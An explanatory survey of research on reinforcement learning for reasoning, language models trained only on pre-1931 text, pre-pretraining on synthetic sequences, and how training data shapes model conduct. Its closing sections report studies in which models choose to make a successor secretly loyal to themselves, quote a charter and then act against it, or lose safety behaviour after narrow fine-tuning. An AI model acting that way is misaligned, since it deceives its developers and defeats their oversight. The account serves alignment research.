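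### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. A random guess at an AIME answer has a 0.1% chance of being correct, but 1,024 independent guesses have about a 64% chance of including the correct answer. Models guess better than that because they can often rule out most numbers.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was guessing by reading its reasoning on the hardest problems themselves. In a set of school-level problems, the base model solved each of 25 problems in fewer than 5% of attempts, and for 24 of these they found at least one answer with correct reasoning. They found such an answer for five of six AIME problems, leaving out an unclear case. They also removed AIME problems that the model could guess without working them out, and the pattern remained.

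One of the paper's two AIME examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model first gets a negative number of people, flags this as impossible and starts again. In its final attempt, it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. The base model can clearly re-examine its own work, but even careful readers can miss a mistake when the final answer is right.

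*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. It also explains why rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning reaches it 20% of the time. The average score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the standard deviation is about 0.5. The average GRPO advantage is then (0.9 − 0.48)/0.5 = +0.84 for sound reasoning and (0.2 − 0.48)/0.5 = −0.56 for unsound reasoning, so training favours sound reasoning on average.

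The proof assumes that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. On a problem with an easy shortcut, unsound reasoning may succeed more often, and training would then favour the shortcut. Even when the assumption holds, a right answer reached by unsound reasoning still gets a positive advantage. Wen and colleagues think this is why R1 needed worked examples at the start. They think DeepSeek's base model didn't connect sound reasoning with right answers strongly enough.

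Wen and colleagues tested the new measure on a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, before and after training with DAPO, an open RL recipe. Yue and colleagues had tested the same pair on the 2024 AIME and found that the base model overtook the RL version given enough attempts. When Wen and colleagues required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, the RL version stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. There were too many answers to read by hand, so they used a smaller model from DeepSeek to judge the reasoning and manually checked its reliability.

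The objection about lucky guesses is weaker in programming, because code seldom passes a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake RL-trained models there too, given enough attempts. But Wen and colleagues cite another study in which an RL-trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems up to 1,024 attempts. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the base models' apparent strength in mathematics, but not all the results.

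### Problems the model never solves

A model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) argues more generally that RL can't make a solution more likely if the base model would never write it, because that solution can't earn a reward. In the paper's experiments, RL made some previously very rare correct answers reachable, but it made more correct answers unreachable.

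Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group is useful. If the model solves a problem with probability p and writes G independent answers, the chance of having at least one right and one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

When the model solves a problem half the time, the chance that it learns anything from a group of eight answers is over 99%. When it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is about 8%, or roughly one group in 13. When it never solves the problem, the chance is zero.

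A test can't easily distinguish a probability of zero from a small one. A run of 256 failures is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 1.2%. The model may therefore be able to solve some problems that count as "unsolved" at 256 attempts, and a training run with enough attempts could find a solution to reinforce.

In ProRL (2025), researchers at NVIDIA suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects, so they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, especially those where the starting model was weak, the trained model solved problems that the starting model never solved in many attempts. On other tasks its pass@k fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked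 solutions, so the gains built on another model's reasoning.

Cai and colleagues deliberately tried to move the limit. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They then had a stronger teacher model write solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or just past the limit. The first model learned to imitate these solutions, then practised with GRPO on problems chosen to be hard for it but still solvable. The researchers repeated the whole cycle three times.

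The experiments used five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RL lowered the average share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8. For Qwen2.5-7B, the new method raised the share of 2024 AIME problems solved from 40% to 52%, whereas ordinary RL lowered it to 27%. The result for Qwen3-8B was less clear, because ordinary RL beat the new method on two of the three tests.

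The title of Cai and colleagues' paper credits RL, but the teacher's solutions also supplied new reasoning. The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of those solutions from that of choosing the right problems. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that distillation can extend a model's range. It is of practical interest because so few worked examples seem to be enough.

Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge reasoning, solved only 17% of the 2024 AIME problems in 256 attempts here, although DeepSeek reported a single-attempt score above 80%. The test setup may have held the models back, perhaps by limiting the length of answers. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to work within that setup.

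### What the base model brings

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues gave the same RL training to two models of about 3 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama. The task was Countdown, a number puzzle in which the player combines several numbers to reach a target. For example, to reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7, a player can multiply 3 by 5 and add 7. Qwen improved much more than Llama.

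The researchers traced the difference to four habits: checking results, going back after a dead end, setting smaller goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed some of these habits before RL, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of the habits before RL, it improved about as much as Qwen. Examples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones.

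They also filtered ordinary mathematical web text for passages that showed these habits and continued Llama's pretraining on those passages, which also let Llama match Qwen's improvement. So at least in this puzzle, RL needed reasoning habits to build on, and rewritten human text could supply them.

Shao and colleagues went further in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which raised its score on a standard mathematics benchmark by more than 20 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by a little under 30 points, and even rewarding wrong answers helped. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little for Llama and Olmo models, and sometimes made them worse.

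A random score carries no information about the right answer, so the improvement must come from something the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, even when it can't run it, and its answers tend to be more accurate when they use code. Shao and colleagues found that the share of answers using code rose under random rewards from about 65% to over 90%. They attribute the rise to GRPO's limit on how far each update can move the model, which tends to favour behaviour that is already common.

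An improvement in a Qwen model therefore isn't enough to show that the model learned anything from the reward. Researchers also need to test other model families and compare the results with those from random rewards. These checks matter for much of the work on self-made tasks because it relies on Qwen. Absolute Zero's much smaller gain with Llama fits the same pattern, although Zhao and colleagues also consider Llama a weaker model.

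Nearly all these experiments, apart from R1-Zero, used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their training runs were also short compared with those of leading developers, and most gave the model one try at a problem before scoring it. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks in which a model acts, receives the result and tries again could produce new reasoning. They cite Silver and Sutton's paper for the last of these. Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size, so limits measured at 7 billion parameters may not apply to much larger systems.

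## What models inherit from the text they are trained on

Reinforcement learning builds on habits that a model picked up from its pretraining text, so the faults of that text matter as well as its strengths. Silver and Sutton argue that human data passes on the mistaken beliefs of its age. Researchers can test this by training a model only on old text and comparing its answers with what people learned later. Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 is a poor substitute because, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*, the instruction doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

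### Models trained only on old text

One of the largest such models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

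In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on text up to 1913. They collected 54 billion tokens, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's libraries, and trained the model on about two and a half passes through the text. GPT-1900, by the developer Michael Hla, is smaller, with 3.29 billion parameters, and was trained on about 22 billion tokens.

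The Decoder's news article *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about 2026, described railways across Europe and steamships that link London and New York in ten days. The model also answered that a second world war was unlikely, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The same answer listed wars that might still break out, including one between China and Japan, which were at war by 1937. These are single conversations, but the answers read like opinions an educated person could have held in 1930.

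### Measuring surprise at later events

A more systematic test measures how improbable a model finds a description of an event. Suppose a description is 100 bytes long, roughly 100 letters and spaces, and the model's probabilities for its tokens multiply to 2⁻¹²⁰. The description then costs 120 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte. Luo and colleagues write the measure as

BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

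where NLL is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole description. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently.

They took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and scored each description together with its year. The table shows the average scores for the base models and for two smaller models trained on nineteenth-century British text.

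| Model | Last year of training text | Bits per byte, earlier events | Bits per byte, later events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |

For a 100-byte description, talkie's increase is about 47 bits, which makes the later description roughly 100 trillion times less probable. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, scored about the same from decade to decade, so the increase is not simply due to later descriptions being harder to predict. Part of it may still come from unfamiliar names and from the year itself, which counts towards the score.

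Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. An answer passed the strict test if it gave the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. For events before its cutoff, the chat version of talkie passed 34.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the better TypewriterLM chat model and 5.6% for GPT-1900. For later events, talkie never passed and TypewriterLM passed about once in 1,168 questions. A recent Gemini model chose the events and marked the answers, so the test favours events that are still famous.

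These tests mostly measure missing facts. A model trained on text up to 1913 has no information about the First World War, just as a person in 1913 had none. Silver and Sutton object to false beliefs, such as a mistaken theory of physics, which can make a model reason badly even when it has every fact it needs.

### How much ability depends on the date

Levine and colleagues used the modern twin to compare general ability as well as knowledge. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on average across standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the text's age, but it does show that a model can learn ordinary verbal and numerical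 skills from text almost a century old.

Modern tests also put historical models at a disadvantage because they are written in modern prose. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest of four endings to an everyday scene. They removed scenes that needed modern knowledge, which barely changed most scores. They then had Claude rewrite some of the remaining scenes in an older style, so that someone baking cookies might bake biscuits at the hearth instead. On the rewritten scenes, the accuracy of TypewriterLM, a historical model, rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Historical models' apparently weaker common sense is therefore partly unfamiliarity with the wording.

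*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) describes an earlier model, GPT-1914, which has 774 million parameters and was trained on books from 1880 to 1914. GPT-1914 also reproduced the style of its period, and did so much better than a present-day model, but its passages were less coherent than GPT-4o's.

### Leaks and scanning errors

A historical model is useful for such tests only if its training data contains no later text. Levine and colleagues filtered documents for anachronisms, but one version of talkie still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model could also produce some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get into the training data when a library catalogue gives the wrong date or an old book has a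 modern introduction.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library catalogues, which may list every volume of a periodical under the year the series began. A report on American mineral resources that began in 1882 thus exposed the model to mentions of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789, exposed an earlier version of the model to mentions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

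The low leakage rates in the recall test are only modest reassurance, because a model that can recall only 6% of the events it was supposed to learn would probably also fail to recall most of the events that leaked in. The standard GPT-1900 base model, which Luo and colleagues tested, was also trained on some text from after 1900, according to the page for a later variant, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

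Old texts also have to be scanned and transcribed before a model can train on them, which introduces errors. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

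Training a historical base model to be a chatbot can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned talkie on material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used Claude to judge its answers during further training. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting an answer into the training data only if almost all its words came from a passage written before 1914.

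### Programming and physics without the later record

Text written up to 1930 contains no Python, so programming tests how far a model trained only on that text can go beyond it. Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with unit tests. They put a few example programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts per problem. The historical models improved slowly with more training computation but did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on web text that included code.

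Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but a one-character edit is weak evidence of that.

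Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the much harder test of whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues present this as a goal and report no attempt. Hla has tried something related with the physics of the atom and of light. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes further pretraining of GPT-1900 on physics texts, followed by RL in which the model had to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Each electron's energy depends on the light's colour, not its brightness, which helped lead Einstein to the idea that light comes in separate packets.

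The model scored 0.58 on the developer's own physics test, and a later version did better. These results don't amount to rediscovering quantum theory, because the developer already knew which observations would matter, while physicists in 1900 had to find that out. If whoever scored the answers also knew the accepted explanation, the reward supplied part of the discovery. And if the training started from the standard base model, its training text may already have included some later physics. None of the observations listed concerns relativity.

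The historical models thus support the criticism that the knowledge in human data is dated. It is still unknown whether a stronger model could correct the errors of its period by reasoning, because the largest of these models has at best the general ability of a language model from around 2020. Its developers describe a GPT-3-level model as their next step.

### Human errors in reasoning

People of any period tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a habit psychologists call belief bias. For example, many people reject the argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" because they know the conclusion is false, even though it follows from the premises. They also tend to accept "All roses are plants; some plants have thorns; so some roses have thorns." Here the conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the thorny plants might all be something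 else.

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave arguments of this kind to several language models and to people. Both were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. The researchers also used the Wason selection task, in which the participant decides which cards to turn over to check an "if … then" rule. People usually find this easier with a familiar social rule than with an arbitrary rule about letters and numbers, and the models also did better with realistic rules.

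Models could show the same bias as people without having copied it from them. True statements are more common in text than false ones, so a model trained to predict text could learn to favour believable conclusions even if every argument in its training data is sound. People may have acquired the bias for a similar reason, since outside logic puzzles a false conclusion is a good sign that something is wrong with the argument. If models learned the bias from the prevalence of true statements, removing bad arguments from the training text would not remove it.

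In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Leonardo Bertolazzi, Sandro Pezzelle and Raffaella Bernardi looked inside models to find out why plausibility biases their judgements of validity. A model represents its input as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found one direction in those numbers that tracked whether an argument was valid and another, very similar, that tracked whether its content was plausible. Pushing a model's internal state along the plausibility direction changed its judgements of validity, and models in which the two directions were closer showed more bias. Separating the directions reduced the bias and improved accuracy, so the models did represent validity to some extent but mixed it up with plausibility.

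Models that reason at length before answering also show human-like biases. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested such models, including DeepSeek-R1, as judges of other models' answers. They were more robust than ordinary language models on factual questions, but claims about what most people prefer or what an authority says could still bias their judgments. Phrases that imitate careful thought, such as "wait, let me think about it", could do the same.

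A program can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so developers could in principle use verifiable rewards to train away models' belief bias on formal arguments. That wouldn't help with everyday arguments, where no program can check how much weight a claim deserves.

### Which documents a model draws on

A model could answer a reasoning question by recalling the answer from its training text or by applying a method it learned from that text. Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish the two in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of a model's answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training. They applied these to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their pretraining text.

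For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a mostly different set of documents. For simple mathematical questions, a document that influenced one question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type. These documents often demonstrated a procedure, for example with a formula or a piece of code. The most influential ones usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results.

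One of the tasks was solving a linear equation. According to these findings, a model that solves 3x + 7 = 22 relies more on pages that show how to isolate an unknown in other equations than on pages that contain this equation or its answer, 5.

The method only approximates the effect of retraining. The sample was also a small part of the pretraining text, so it may have missed some pages containing the answers, and the tasks were easy. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea with a fine-tuning experiment. Models fine-tuned on the source code of programs, without any examples of their inputs and outputs, gained some ability to work out what those programs would return.

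This evidence suggests that human text contains more than dated beliefs. A page of algebra from 1900 teaches its method as well as one from last year. The evidence also raises the possibility that a model could learn general procedures from something other than human text.

### Training on patterns from cellular automata

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tried this with grids of cells like the cellular automata described earlier. Each grid was 12 by 12 cells, and each cell was in one of ten states. A small neural network with random parameters set each cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. The researchers used a new random network for every sequence, so a model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the grids so far. They kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not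 shrink below half their size, which removed the very repetitive ones.

Lee and colleagues first trained each model on 164 million tokens of these sequences, in a stage called pre-pretraining, and then on ordinary text. They measured the result with perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices for the next token. For models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, the extra stage generally lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%, and models reached a given perplexity up to 1.6 times faster. A 6% reduction is equivalent to about 0.09 fewer bits per token.

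The extra stage even worked better than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Gains on reasoning tests were smaller. The share of school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9% on one problem set.

Lee and colleagues then reset different parts of the model before training it on text. Resetting the attention layers, which let a model relate each token to earlier ones, did the most damage, so most of the useful learning probably took place there. Simpler patterns from the automata helped more with computer code, while more complex ones helped more with web pages.

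*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel, Ruis and colleagues, October 2026) challenged these gains. The team repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a 5.4% improvement. They then changed only the size of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. This change improved the model that had not been pre-pretrained by 9%, and the advantage of the automata disappeared. Pre-pretraining had apparently been making up for poorly chosen starting values.

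A second set of experiments fixed the total computation, so training on artificial tokens left less for text. Under this limit, the artificial stage never improved predictions of text, whether it consisted of automata, nested brackets or a small invented language of names and values. It didn't help even when the model had only 100 million tokens of text and had to reread them many times. When the artificial stage used additional computation instead, it helped models with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those with one billion. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, so the result suggests this kind of data would be of little use to them.

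Models also forgot the artificial patterns soon after training switched to text. Mixing the patterns into the text throughout training prevented this, but didn't make the models significantly better at predicting text either.

Stern and colleagues trained their largest model, which had 881 million parameters, on 50 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 98 billion tokens, which takes roughly seven times as much computation, and reported that the gains grew with scale. Nobody has yet repeated the larger experiment with the better starting values. Stern and colleagues didn't search for the best amount of automaton data after changing those values in the 400-million-parameter test.

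Other evidence suggests that artificial sequences teach something general. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) searches for programs whose output makes good first-stage training data. Programs chosen for their effect on Wikipedia text also helped with children's stories and computer code. Programs chosen for their effect on two planning puzzles helped with language about as much as programs chosen for language. *PRECOCIAL* attributes this to shared skills such as tracking nested structures and changing states.

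### Two models that start from nothing

In the automaton experiments, people chose the type of sequence, and the model later trained on human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removed both the human choice of sequence type and the human text. It started with two small models with random parameters, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language. A computer runs them, and the learner trains to predict the output one byte at a time. For example, one program starts with 1 and repeatedly prints the number and adds 2, so the learner sees 1, 3, 5, 7, 9.

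The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs. Rewarding difficulty would fail, because a program that prints random numbers is as difficult as possible and teaches nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead use

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ δ⟩|

where ∇L(y) describes how the learner's parameters would have to change to predict the output y better, δ is how they have changed over the second half of training so far, and P rescales each parameter's change. The reward is large when a new sequence pushes the learner further along a line on which it has already been making progress. A sequence the learner has mastered hardly pushes it at all, and random numbers push it in unrelated directions.

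By round 512 of training, the generator had written a program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers found no program that produced the sequence among 164 million written at random.

They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music, computer code and DNA without training it on any of them. Its predictions improved steadily as the two models trained for longer and grew larger. The learner improved much more slowly when trained on random programs, so the gain came from the generator's choices. Sequences from artificial grammars designed by people still worked better for text and code, while self-play worked better for images and sound.

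The learner could also pick up a task from examples in its input. Given pairs of numbers with their sums, it first copied numbers it had just seen. After about four examples, it began to get the last four binary digits of the sum right, and after eight it got the remaining digits right too.

To explain these results, Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model learns from data into two parts and write its prediction error as

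L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the size of the model and E is the error that no amount of training removes. D_u is the amount of universal structure in the data, such as repetition and nesting, and D_c is the amount of information about the particular world that produced it. Self-play can increase D_u for as long as the computer runs. It cannot increase D_c, so the third term never shrinks and the error stops falling at a higher level than it would with real data.

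No amount of self-play could therefore teach the learner the capital of France or the boiling point of water. The researchers state this limit and do not propose the method as a replacement for natural data. Tel Aviv University repeated this caveat when it publicised the study in November 2026 and added that the method could help future systems learn faster once they are trained on real data, according to Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026).

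The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as talkie, so the steady improvement may not continue at useful sizes. "Zero data" is a slight overstatement, because the researchers used web text and DNA to choose training settings such as the learning rate. However, they did not train either model's parameters on anything a person had written.

Stern and colleagues' results are consistent with these. They show that artificial sequences add little once a model has trained on plenty of text, whereas Cowsik and colleagues show what a model can learn from such sequences without any text. Both results make sense if ordinary text already teaches the same universal structure, along with facts that no program could generate.

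## How training data changes a model's conduct

The self-play learner trained without human text provides no evidence on whether such a system would share human values, because it never learned to read questions about them. A direct test would compare two equally capable systems, one trained with human text and one without, but none of the experiments discussed here does this. Researchers have instead changed part of the human text, or further trained an existing model on a narrow task, then measured how the model behaves. AI safety researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues things its developers and users do not want.

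### Adding and removing writing about AI

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI systems, from novels about hostile machines to research papers about deceptive ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether a model learns how to behave from such writing. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining, varying the material about AI.

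The first model was trained on the ordinary text. For the second, a keyword filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text, including most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. Language models wrote these documents, which made up about 1% of the training text.

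The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to other situations. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned option. The scores after post-training were measured with a prompt that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

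| Training text | Before post-training, matching questions | Before post-training, other questions | After post-training, matching questions | After post-training, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

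Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and most of the benefit remained after post-training. However, the starting point was not very bad. The model chose the misaligned option 44.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice, so it may have had no settled tendency.

The good examples were also very close to the test. Each matching question had about 2,800 documents that described similar situations and explained why the AI system rejected the misaligned option. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the characters a kind AI companion, but fiction helped far less. Olmo 2, a different model of similar size, picked the misaligned option only 7.7% of the time on the matching questions with the same prompt. Developers can therefore reach a low rate on this test without adding such documents.

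The model trained on text about badly behaved AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Timing also seems to matter. When the researchers added the bad examples only during midtraining, the rate of bad behaviour after post-training was 42.3%, about twice as high as when they added them throughout training. They suggest that early exposure helps a model recognise bad behaviour, which makes that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. They trained only one model for each condition, so some of these differences may be chance.

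Adding the good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The post-training consisted of fine-tuning on about two million conversations, then training on pairs of better and worse answers. It did not include RL with verifiable rewards, which developers now use heavily.

### Writing values into ordinary documents

Developers can also change how a model learns from text that has nothing to do with AI. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model to supervise pretraining. Their method splits each document into 128-token pieces and has the student model write its own versions of the next piece. The stronger model compares these with the original or a cleaned-up rewrite, and training favours the best version. If a document turns abusive, the student learns to move away from the abuse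 instead of continuing it.

The student was a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters that had finished its normal pretraining. Its average score on five safety tests rose from 76.9 to 91.1, while ordinary training on the same text lowered it to 75.5. General ability improved slightly. These scores are from the end of this stage, before any post-training.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the student from scratch. The method reached a safety score of 97.5, compared with 85.2 for ordinary pretraining, but simply training the student to predict the rewritten pieces reached 96.7. High safety scores can also be misleading, because meaningless text counts as safe. One version of the student collapsed into writing strings of meaningless words and symbols.

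Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to give a model a character of its own from the beginning. They wrote a constitution (a list of principles for an AI assistant) and had another model add short first-person comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents. A comment after a passage about a scam, for instance, might explain why the speaker would not help with one. The comments made up about 0.5% of the training text. Post-training then taught the model to answer users in the same voice.

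The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers compared adding the comments throughout pretraining with adding the same comments only at the end. They tested the models on moral dilemmas that the comments did not address. In one, an AI system discovers that someone has faked trial results for a life-saving drug, and must either report the fraud or hide it so that patients can keep getting the drug.

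Models trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than models with ordinary pretraining, and 19 points less often than models given the comments late. For smaller models trained on less text, the differences were only about 2 and 4 points. The models with early comments also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. But late comments worked just as well for teaching models to resist users who try to trick them into helping with something harmful.

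This partly conflicts with the results of Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit by adding documents near the end of pretraining. Their documents dealt with the same kinds of situations as the test, and a model may need less time to learn specific answers than principles it can apply elsewhere. Both teams measured which option a small model preferred in a written scenario, and neither observed a model carrying out a long task with real tools.

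### What later training undoes

Minder and colleagues further trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples unrelated to values. On one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. The models with early comments also followed their constitution less well, though still better than the other models did. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples reversed most of the damage. The researchers did not test whether the character persists after reinforcement learning.

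In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares the work out fairly, and others on documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models to do the job on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest.

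When the two choices later differed, the largest model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and its counterpart trained on profit took the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the documents determined which motive a model learned from ambiguous examples. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite motive. The first model then followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second took the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

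The 2% had this much influence because the unchanged examples fit both motives, so only the changed ones showed which to follow. Real training data contains mistakes, and real reward functions have loopholes. A few of either could push a model away from values described in millions of words it was trained on.

The change was also hard to notice. In ordinary conversation, the model that had switched to profit still described the charter accurately and said it preferred following the rules. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used RL instead of the examples, and a model trained on the charter sometimes quoted it in its chain of thought and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. A model's statements about its values are therefore weak evidence of how it will act.

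The documents also taught rules poorly unless they showed somebody applying them. The charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples used only five. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the charter. The advantage shrank when the researchers replaced the worked examples of those two clauses in the midtraining documents with general descriptions.

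These experiments used an artificial task, and most conditions had a single training run. Results from the leading developers are mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of such midtraining tend to disappear when a model later learns to reason at length. Researchers at Anthropic found that training a model on documents about a constitution improved its behaviour in new situations, and that the improvement could survive RL.

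### Removing dangerous knowledge

Human text also contains facts that people could use to cause harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and Tice and colleagues later used the one trained on unfiltered data as their baseline. The strict filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of technical keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version passed flagged midtraining documents to a small classifier, which restored many of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

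The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Many of the questions were too easy to guess. Each had four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the options were never shown side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

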